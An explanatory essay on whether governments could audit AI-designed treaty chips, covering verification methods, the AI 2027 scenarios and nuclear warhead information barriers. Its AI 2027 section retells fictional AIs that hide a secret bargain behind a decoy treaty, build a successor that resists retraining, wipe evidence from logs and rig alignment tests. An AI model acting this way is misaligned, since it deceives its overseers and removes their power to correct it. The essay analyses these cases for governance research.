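# Whether human governments can audit treaty machinery designed by superintelligences

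## What treaty machinery is and what auditing it involves

Treaty machinery is the set of chips, monitoring devices, software and inspection procedures that detect or prevent breaches of an international agreement. Older treaties have machinery too, such as seismometers that register underground nuclear tests and numbered seals that inspectors leave on containers of uranium. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would need its own, and some scenarios of advanced AI assume that AI systems would design it. The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, with its treaty AI Consensus-1, is one example. Two rival governments are offered a treaty and a complete set of enforcement devices designed by AI systems far more capable than any human engineer. The devices may well be excellent, but the governments' own engineers cannot understand how they work, and each government still has to decide whether to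 let the devices into its data centres.

Most of what the two governments sign would be technical annexes. The political text might take only a few pages, stating for example that neither side will train an AI system above a certain size. One annex might contain the blueprint and software for an enforcement chip, a processor that refuses to run computations the treaty forbids. Others would describe the monitoring devices for network cables, the timetable for scrapping older chips and the rules for inspectors' visits. A government that signs the treaty commits itself both to words its lawyers have read and to whatever the devices in the annexes actually do.

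The worst case is a hidden function, which engineers often call a backdoor. This is behaviour that a designer deliberately built into a device and left out of its specification. It could let one state shut down the other's data centres, or train forbidden systems while the monitors report nothing. If an AI designed the device, the hidden function might serve neither state.

### How states verify an agreement

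Verification covers any method states use to assess each other's compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates unilateral methods, such as satellite photography and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. Technical papers call the inspected party the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier". Under some agreements, each state is both.

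Cooperative verification usually starts with a declaration. The inspected party lists its relevant sites and equipment, and inspectors then visit and compare the list with what they find. Between visits, inspectors rely on instruments such as cameras and seals. These need to be tamper-evident, meaning that opening or altering them leaves a visible trace.

When there are too many items to examine them all, as with AI chips, inspectors take a random sample. Suppose a state declares a million chips and has secretly altered one in every hundred. An inspector who draws 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or roughly 0.05. If the state has altered only ten of the million, the same sample has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, and the inspector would have to examine some 260,000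 chips to raise that to 95 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but mostly misses cheating on a small scale. Whether that is good enough depends on the item. Ten altered processors are too few to train a large AI system, but ten altered monitoring devices in the right places might conceal one. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they examine it.

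All of this requires the inspected party to give up some secrecy. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would have exposed biotechnology firms' trade secrets. States held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had solved the verification problem. Better verification methods can make a treaty possible, as new ways of verifying missiles did for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

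### Why AI agreements centre on chips

Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy while leaving the original in place. Computing power comes from physical chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity, so Harack and colleagues regard it as the input that governments can most easily control.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same hardware can do both permitted and forbidden work. A satellite image gives the rough size of a data centre, and other intelligence may reveal what hardware is inside. But to learn which computations a rival is running, a state needs the rival's cooperation and some device close to the computation.

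That device can sit on the AI chip or elsewhere, such as in the networking equipment. Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new mechanisms to the chips. Chipmakers guard their designs closely, and new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. Nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and methods that might do so would destroy it. Separate devices can use older, simpler manufacturing, perhaps with both states watching, and might be ready after several months of focused work. Current hardware proposals are similarly divided. Some depend on a jointly trusted chip, meaning one that both rivals accept as free of hidden functions, and others try to avoid needing one.

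They estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. That is fairly encouraging, but it depends on states reviewing each other's code and inspecting each other's hardware, which is of little use if the reviewers do not understand what they are examining.

### Three checks on a lock

The example of a lock, a much simpler device, shows what an audit has to establish. Two governments share a strongroom and want a lock that opens for two keys and no others. Both have almost no locksmiths. A brilliant locksmith whose motives they do not know offers to make the lock.

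The specification check tests whether the written requirement matches what the governments agreed. Suppose the order reads "the lock shall open for key A and key B". One government may have wanted a door that either key could open alone, and the other a door that needs both keys together. The order also omits "and no others", so a lock that also opens with a hairpin would satisfy it. Finding these mistakes requires suspicious readers who remember the negotiation, but no knowledge of locks. A real AI treaty would be harder to check, because somebody has to translate a phrase like "large training run" into quantities that a chip can measure, and that translation can change the meaning.

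The next step is the design check, which establishes whether the design meets the specification and does nothing else. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing that it does nothing else. A competent person can study a drawing with five pins and a spring until they can explain every part. If the drawing has forty thousand parts, many with no purpose the reader can make out, the reader can't tell whether one of them is there for a third key.

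The conformity check tests whether each lock matches the drawings when it leaves the factory, and whether it still matches them years later, after cleaners, repairmen and possibly burglars have had access to it. In principle, an inspector can do this by measurement, without knowing why any part has the shape it has. But the inspector needs a gauge, and the gauge becomes a trusted part, meaning one that would defeat the whole system if it failed or had been rigged. Engineers call the sum of such parts the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small. The conformity check also can't detect a bad design. If the third key is in the drawings, every lock will pass, so inspecting more locks won't reveal the problem.

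If the two governments test the lock without studying its drawings, they can confirm that their own keys work, but they won't know whether a third key would also open it. With a cheap lock that has five pins and six possible depths for each, they could find out by cutting and trying all 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys. An electronic lock with a 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take around 10¹⁹ years.

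Even testing every possible key would not rule out a secret way to open the lock, such as holding a magnet against the door frame or making a particular sequence of half-turns on a particular date. Testers can try only the methods they think of, and a designer much cleverer than they are will have thought of others.

### Why checking can be easier than inventing

People can still often check the work of a superior mind with little effort. For example, 8,616,460,799 is the product of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). Someone searching for those primes by hand could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but would go through more than eight thousand primes before reaching the right one. Someone given the answer, 89,681 × 96,079, needs only one multiplication to check that the product is correct. When the number is hundreds of digits long, the search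 is hopeless for ordinary computers, but the multiplication is still easy.

The person who multiplies the two factors does not need to trust whoever supplied them or understand how they were found, because the product is the same even if they came from a liar or an incomprehensible machine. If every question about treaty machinery could be checked this way, it would hardly matter that the designer is more capable than the auditor.

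But the inventor can hand over the factorisation for inspection, whereas someone who claims that a chip has no hidden function has nothing to hand over, because the claim is that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between states. A government can prove that it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but a government without the capability may struggle to produce convincing evidence that it lacks it.

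Inspectors have ways of working around this. They base the process on declarations, in which a state makes concrete claims about a limited number of things, and they look separately for whatever the declarations leave out. They can also track scarce resources such as chips. If a state owns a known number of chips and can account for the work of nearly all of them, it has little computing power left for anything illicit, unless it has been making chips in secret. This accounting works well for large quantities but much less well for a hidden function, which may occupy so little of a chip that no accounting of area or electricity would reveal it.

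Mathematics is a more hopeful precedent. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime shows that something is absent among infinitely many numbers, and it fits in a paragraph that a schoolchild can follow. People can therefore check that something is absent when the object is exactly defined and someone supplies an argument that covers every case. An AI designer could in principle supply such an argument with its blueprint. The argument would apply only to the blueprint, so governments would still have to check that the blueprint matches their intentions and that the manufactured chip matches the blueprint.

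### US-China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, but they have no treaty on AI with verification provisions.

US and Chinese negotiators held a first session on AI during trade consultations on 20–23 September 2026, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. A summit in Washington followed within days. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not refer to machines beyond human ability. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify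 using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. Even if the channel worked, it would not give either government a way to check the other's account of an incident.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written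 statement from the talks contains this agreement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how they could do so with present tools, because each would have to verify that a certain kind of event never happens inside its rival's military command, one of the most secret parts of a state.

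*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that the United States and China had set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. Expectations are modest. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Military contacts have grown, however. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists November meetings on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters at sea. In early December, the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

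The slow pace is a problem if advanced AI arrives quickly. Harack and colleagues estimate that work on machinery for regulating AI would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification could begin. If governments have not done this work by the time they receive an AI-designed treaty, they will have no human-designed system to compare its machinery with and few inspectors who have examined such a system.

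## The treaty chips in AI 2027 and what its humans can inspect

Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as fiction. It describes month by month how an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, might race to build AI systems far beyond human ability. The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. In both endings, the United States and China later sign a treaty with Consensus-1 at its centre.

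A third version followed in January 2026, in Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it served the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he ended up with something close to the original device. He does not know whether this reflects his own lack of imagination or something true about the world.

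### The race ending

In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028 officials accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends. A few sceptics point out that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and that these are not deductive proofs. Their opponents readily agree that they are not proofs, but reply that nothing bad has happened so far.

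Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each AI then persuades its own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. By 2029, both countries are heavily armed, and the AIs propose to resolve the standoff by replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. International monitors watch America ceremonially replace the chips that ran Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the two countries agree to make new chips that can run only AIs with the agreed goals.

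The replacement the monitors see is genuine. But Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Joint design is a sensible precaution against sabotage by the other country, because the American and Chinese designers each have strong reason to look for the other's backdoors and remove them. But joint design gives no protection when both designers want something that both governments would refuse.

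### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with AIs whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028, this work has produced Safer-4, which is superintelligent. The reader learns that Safer-4 is aligned, unlike DeepCent-2.

The two governments consider a treaty in December 2027 but do not sign one. Their engineers are already working on ways to enforce a treaty and think they might succeed, though neither government is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. Both sign seven months later. By then, public opinion has moved in favour of a deal and the pace of progress has made people uneasy. The AIs also now make what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a compelling case that verification will be reliable. Nobody in the story describes a human audit that confirms their claim.

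The real negotiation takes place between the AIs. DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese leadership's knowledge, admits that it doesn't care about China and asks for an offer. They agree that Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do more or less what it likes on Earth, and will accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources in space.

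Since neither AI trusts the other, they need something to enforce their bargain. They also write a second treaty for the public, which AI 2027 calls a decoy, and it gives both governments practically everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce both the decoy and the secret bargain. Its duty to the AIs' terms will override any later order or attempt to retrain it. The AIs will also design hardware that can run only Consensus-1.

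DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole conversation. The Americans are therefore much better informed than the Chinese, but they have not checked the facts themselves. AI 2027 suggests, for example, that DeepCent-2 might hide its admission in euphemisms scattered through its public writing. Safer-4 would understand the euphemisms, but people would have to trust its interpretation.

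In August 2028 chip factories begin converting to tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. Each side upgrades its data centres in steps, under standard international monitoring. Around 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage the government's efforts to suppress protests, and the Communist Party falls from power, realising only then that DeepCent-2 has betrayed it.

### The 2026 scenario and its year without treaty chips

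Veld's version has three AI designers. Elara-3 is American and aligned. Deep-2 is Chinese and misaligned. Agent-4 has escaped from OpenBrain, and more than a dozen governments have begun to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have built enough conventional and biological weapons to make a credible threat, and they offer a settlement that gives Deep-2 half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 will enforce both this division and a public arms-control treaty for AI. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House. The other two tell their governments about the arms-control treaty but not the division of space.

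In this version the treaty is ready long before the hardware. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs estimate that factories will need nearly a year to make enough new ones. Until then, the governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the processors that stay on, both of which inspectors can confirm by looking. The remaining processors can still answer users' questions, but they can't train a large new model together, because that requires thousands of processors to constantly exchange intermediate results.

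Inspectors can verify a shutdown without understanding any AI-designed device. They only need to check whether the machines are on or off, and a data centre that has been shut down should draw very little electricity. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues call a shutdown the most reliable form of verification because it is so simple, but also an extremely costly one.

Veld describes AI companies rationing access and withdrawing their most expensive models, and the economy falling into disarray, even though only 13 per cent of AI computing power had been serving outside users before the shutdown. The measures also do nothing about undeclared chips, which intelligence agencies hope to keep below 5 per cent of the total. If they only just succeed, the hidden chips will have about half the computing power of the chips still running legally, and their cables will be uncut. The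 appendix to *AI 2027* treats a hidden cluster of this size as a fairly minor concern in the short run, since it could do research only about 5 per cent as fast as before. Over a longer period, whichever country was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

During 2028 the governments fit large computing clusters with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that nobody is using the machines for training, and they lift the restrictions on cables. The first treaty chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Inspectors who could once rely on a cut cable now have to rely on the new devices. The economy recovers as each device comes into use, and a government under this kind of economic pressure has a strong reason to accept machinery before anyone has finished examining it.

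### Why a majority of the chips is enough

*AI 2027* argues that inspectors need to find only a supermajority of the chips on each side for the treaty to hold, because a country that wanted to break it would first have to win a civil war against its own data centres.

AI 2027 gives the example of one side defecting when 30 per cent of the chips have been replaced. Suppose that each country has 100 units of computing power, and that military strength is proportional to it. The defector keeps control of 70 units. It faces the 30 units at home that already run Consensus-1 and all 100 of its rival's, so it has 70 units against 130.

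The example works less well if the countries are unequal. After the American companies merge in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. If the stronger country has 500 units to the weaker one's 100 and defects when 30 per cent of chips have been replaced, it has 350 units against 250 and may well win. The two sides become equal only when 40 per cent have been replaced, at 300 units each. In general, if the stronger country has *r* times the computing power of the weaker one, the forces balance when the replaced share is (*r* − 1)/(2*r*). This share is always below one half, because once half the chips have been replaced, the defector's own treaty chips match the chips it still controls. Replacing a supermajority of chips therefore deters even a country with an overwhelming lead.

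The dangerous period is early in the replacement, and the plan addresses this in two ways. The countries move in matched steps, so that both finish at about the same time and neither gains an advantage by breaking the deal. They can also replace their most important chips first, so that well before the halfway point, either country would lose a lot by defecting.

AI 2027 predicts that both countries will hide some data centres. Once the treaty AI runs on most of a country's infrastructure, it has a duty to search for the hidden sites and expose them. This would improve on random sampling, which tends to miss small-scale cheating, because a few hundred concealed chips could not overpower the majority running the treaty AI.

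This arithmetic assumes that the new chips will enforce the treaty that the governments have read. If Consensus-1 also serves a secret bargain, the same majority of chips will defend that bargain. A government that discovered the deception after more than half the chips had been replaced would have to defeat most of its own computing power to remove Consensus-1. It could not retrain Consensus-1 instead, because the AIs designed it to resist retraining. Humans would therefore have to finish any audit of the design while the new chips were still a minority. In the slowdown ending, the full replacement takes several months.

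### What the three checks would find

In all three stories the written terms would probably pass a specification check by the governments' lawyers. The decoy treaty gives China almost everything it wants, and a suspicious reader in Beijing could find no reason to object to any clause. The terms in the race ending are more doubtful, because nobody has defined the "flourishing" of two countries in a way that a chip or an inspector could measure, and a very wide range of behaviour would satisfy the requirement. But better drafting would not have saved either government, because the AIs built the device to terms that were not in the public text.

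The secret bargain is a hidden function, which the design check is meant to find. That check has to cover two designs, the chip and the AI that runs on it. The chip has to recognise Consensus-1 and block everything else. AI 2027 does not explain how it would do so, but phones and games consoles already do something similar. Their processors hold a key from the manufacturer and will not start software that lacks a matching digital signature. Human engineers understand this method well and might be able to check that part of a treaty chip, provided the designers had kept the rest of the chip simple enough to rule out a way around it.

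The AI is much harder to examine. Its loyalty to the secret bargain would be part of its goals, which engineers cannot look up like a line in an ordinary program. AI 2027 describes this problem early in the story, when the AIs are still fairly weak. A company can train a model on written goals and rules, but it cannot check whether the training worked. It can only observe that the model seems to be following the rules so far. Even a flawless treaty chip would therefore carry out the secret bargain, because its job is to run Consensus-1 and nothing else.

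In Veld's scenario, the three AIs that designed Consensus-1 are fairly certain that they have built the division of space into its goals, but they can't be sure, because alignment is difficult for them too. If the designers can't be sure, human auditors working from a blueprint have little chance of verifying those goals.

The humans can carry out only the conformity check. Inspectors can count the old chips as they leave and the new ones as they arrive, and look for signs of tampering. They could also confirm that every data centre holds an identical copy of Consensus-1 by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. But every faithful copy contains the AIs' secret bargain. The AIs need a majority of chips to run Consensus-1 before their own deal is safe, so inspectors who insist on complete replacement help enforce that deal.

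Veld explains why the leaders in his story accept the device anyway. They believe the treaty is much narrower than it is. They are also far less intelligent than Agent-4 and Deep-2, cannot extract a binding commitment from them, and have few alternatives other than war. The AIs trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, and no government has that kind of evidence.

### Tests that neither side can rely on

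If people cannot read an AI's goals, they might still test for them. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats attempt this at a summit in June 2028, a month before the treaty. They tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model itself. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres.

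As a precaution, China has its older AI models, which are weaker and presumably easier to trust, build the tests from the design and carry them out, instead of running American software. The tests wrongly indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The talks stall after the American diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security across China's data centres.

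AI 2027 never reveals what went wrong, but the diplomats' question suggests the most likely explanation. The older models ran on machines that DeepCent-2 protected, so the AI under examination controlled a security system that the test relied on. Using a weaker auditor, an approach that researchers have begun to study in real experiments, could not solve that problem. China would have needed computers that DeepCent-2 had never been able to access.

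An earlier interrogation in the same ending goes much better. OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is concealing what it has learned about the inner workings of AI systems. They take frozen copies of it from different weeks, isolate them from one another and ask each the same questions. All the copies claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but when the researchers press for details, the copies can't coordinate a story and begin to contradict each other. The techniques turn out to be complicated, but humans can understand them. Governments could question the designers of a treaty chip in the same way, asking isolated copies what each part of the blueprint is for. They would need real control over the isolation and experts who knew enough to ask probing questions. Contradictory answers would be easier to interpret than consistent ones, which the copies might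 have prepared in advance.

In Veld's scenario, the US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of both AIs the full records of both systems. Within a week, the copies run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human scientists find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the White House shuts it down.

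Ambiguous evidence was enough to reject Agent-4, because a government can reasonably switch off an AI that is probably dangerous. Accepting Consensus-1 means installing an AI in most of the country's data centres and giving it priority over all future orders. That requires much stronger evidence, which these tests did not provide.

The published results don't produce agreement between the two countries either. Chinese researchers rely heavily on their own AI, then called Deep-1, to interpret the results. Deep-1 is secretly allied with Agent-4 and encourages the researchers to doubt the findings. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two.

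Lie detectors have the same problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider in a footnote whether advanced AIs could build excellent ones, so that the White House could warn China about DeepCent-2 and take a test to show it was telling the truth. China would not trust a detector built by American AIs. It could not rely on one built by its own AIs either, because they might have rigged it to make the Americans appear to be lying. A useful detector would have to come from a source that both governments trusted and neither side's AIs could influence, and no such source is available by that stage of the story.

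### The authors' position and their critics

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not regard co-designed treaty AIs as a bad idea in themselves. They write that if researchers had solved how to align superintelligent systems, governments could make treaties far more detailed and easier to verify than today's, because anyone who can align an AI to a company's written rules can align it to a treaty. They call this impossible today but expect it to be easy once alignment is solved, although monitoring the replacement would still be tricky. By the same reasoning, governments that cannot tell whether an AI follows a company's rules cannot tell whether it follows a treaty.

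*AI 2027* does not propose the treaty as a plan. The introduction to its web version says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and an appendix describes the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment as optimistic. Lifland told AXRP that humanity "barely got by" in that ending. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same authors recommend a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They first moved their forecast dates later, then partly back again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

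In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that *AI 2027* implicitly assumes the leading AI, first Agent-5 and then Consensus-1, will rapidly gain godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else falls behind. He adds that his criticism becomes stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. If he is right, the treaty chips look less hopeless to audit. Slower progress would give engineers years to study each generation of hardware, and governments might have several AIs of similar ability to help them examine a design.

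Readers of Veld's scenario raised more specific doubts in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. One argued that as Consensus-1 grew more complex, the human committee in charge would lose the ability to audit its decisions and could only ratify them. The scenario doesn't need a claim this strong, because its leaders fail to audit the design before Consensus-1 makes any decisions. Another reader asked why other countries would sign when they had good reason to distrust the enforcement and to wonder why the United States was giving up its lead. Veld would presumably answer that they fear war and that AIs who want the treaty signed are advising them. That is plausible for governments that already depend on Agent-4, but less so for the others. The same reader noticed that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove their military strength to Elara-3 while keeping their weapons secret, a problem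 that human states also face when they inspect each other.

In his remarks on the scenario for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also wrote that a few months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. When AXRP asked Lifland whether the world would really end up with a single AI, he said he was unsure and that Consensus-1 might behave much like two AIs that had agreed to cooperate. For an auditor, the number of independent designs matters more than the number of AIs. If America and China ran different treaty chips from designers with no common interest, a hidden function in one would not automatically be present in the other. In all three stories the AIs put the same design in both countries, which is how their secret bargain gets its majority.

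## Nuclear warhead inspection: electronics that neither side could trust

Engineers have been trying since the late 1980s to build an inspection device that two rival states would both accept. The device only has to confirm that the object in a container is a nuclear warhead. It is far simpler than a treaty chip, and people designed every version of it.

Earlier arms treaties mostly avoided inspecting warheads. They limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide, and used agreed rules to work out how many warheads each carried. If a treaty covered warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, inspectors would have to tell a real warhead from a dummy. Modern warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which emit radiation that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But a good measurement also reveals the amount and arrangement of the material.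 Nuclear states guard that information more closely than almost anything else, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars them from helping non-nuclear states obtain it.

The usual solution is an information barrier, a system that takes the full measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows only a pass or a fail, typically as a green or red light. The inspected party, called the host in papers on warheads, examines the device to check that it won't leak the secret data, which engineers call certification. The inspectors examine it to check that the light depends on the data, which engineers call authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes each as relatively straightforward on its own. Doing both is difficult because a barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides the information that inspectors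 would need to check the reading.

In the early 2000s, American officials showed Russian inspectors a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were genuine. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American system that shut itself down whenever anyone tried to breach the barrier. The shutdown protects the host's secrets but doesn't show a visitor that the light is accurate.

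### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to let the agency monitor plutonium and uranium that the two states no longer needed for weapons. Much of it was still in secret shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the effort in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties decided against verifying that items were actual warheads, because doing so raised much greater security concerns, and settled for confirming that each container held weapons material. They also looked for a measurement that could not reveal secrets, but found none and used information barriers instead.

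They had time to work out a method only for plutonium. According to Mayhew (2021) in *Verification Is Possible*, the device checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. The prototype, known as AVNG, was a large box with a light for each result. *Testing the AVNG* gives the minimum as two kilograms, and the box counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it contained less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.

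A diplomat could do a specification check on these questions and would soon find a weakness. A host that took four kilograms of plutonium out of a weapon could put 2.1 kilograms in the container, keep the other 1.9 and still get three green lights. Glaser, Barak and Goldston make the general point in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the thresholds knows exactly which ways of cheating will go undetected. Tighter thresholds would leave less room to cheat, but they would also reveal more about the weapon to the inspectors.

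The parties had more trouble agreeing who should supply the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the Americans and Russians would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might then reject it without giving a reason, or never give it back. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it while they had it. The working group eventually agreed that all three parties should design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could do so.

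Work on the prototype continued without the IAEA. Smith writes in *AVNG* that all three parties had contributed to the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear institute in Sarov, built it. Russian and American specialists watched it measure several kilograms of plutonium there in June 2009. The box had an open mode, which displayed all the data when the material was not secret, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Visitors could use the open mode to confirm that the detectors worked, but not that the box behaved the same way in secure mode. A dishonest designer could have made switching to secure mode also turn on the cheating.

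Shea quotes the working group's favourable final report, which found "no technical problem" to stop the IAEA from verifying such material. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues blame the initiative's failure mainly on lost political momentum, but they also list equipment authentication as an unresolved question. Both accounts can be right. The engineers had shown that a box could measure plutonium without revealing secrets, and the tests satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have needed its own reasons to trust what the box's lights showed.

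### Choosing units at random

The host fears that the inspectors will add a transmitter to the device, and the inspectors fear that the host will rig its lights, so each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a procedure that lets the host go last without giving it control over the result.

Engineers from both sides design the device together. Neither side may include a "black box", an element that the other does not fully understand. The host then examines and approves several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and one or more to take home, and both sides seal the rest as spares. At home the inspectors can cut their copies open and run any test they like. The host keeps the copy that will measure the warhead, but could not have known in advance which one the inspectors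 would pick.

Suppose the host supplies 20 units, two of them secretly altered, and the inspectors take ten apart. The host escapes detection only if both altered units are among the ten the inspectors leave intact. The chance of that is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 76 per cent chance of catching at least one.

The host's prospects are worse than that figure suggests, because it also needs the inspectors to choose an altered unit for the inspection itself. With two altered units, the chance that the inspectors use one and miss the other is 2/20 × 9/19, or just under 5 per cent. Altering only one gives the host a 5 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of exposure, and altering three or more worsens its odds. If the inspectors took apart all 19 unused units, a host that had altered one would still succeed 5 per cent of the time but would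 be caught the other 95 per cent.

If inspectors recognise an altered unit only half the time when they open one, the 76 per cent falls to 44. The figures also assume that nobody swaps any units. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding the units from selection to use could become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities of random selection are "not well understood". Testing the chosen unit on site is also awkward, because inspectors would like to measure a sample with it whose contents the host does not know, but the host owns all the plutonium and controls the building.

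Random selection tests only whether the units match the design, so, as with the lock, it cannot reveal a design flaw that all 20 units share. The procedure relies on joint design to prevent such flaws, and that works only if both sides' engineers can explain every part.

### Britain and Norway try joint design

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the partnership the first of its kind between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. The device checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. It runs on batteries and uses ordinary commercial parts. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested the device again on standard samples in 2014.

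The developers wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which programmers can read fairly easily. But inspectors would also have to trust the compiler, the complicated program that translates Ada into the chip's instructions, because a rigged compiler could insert a hidden function that appears nowhere in the source code. The other version was in assembly code, which is much more tedious to read but corresponds almost line for line to the chip's instructions. It needs only a simple translator, so inspectors would have less to trust.

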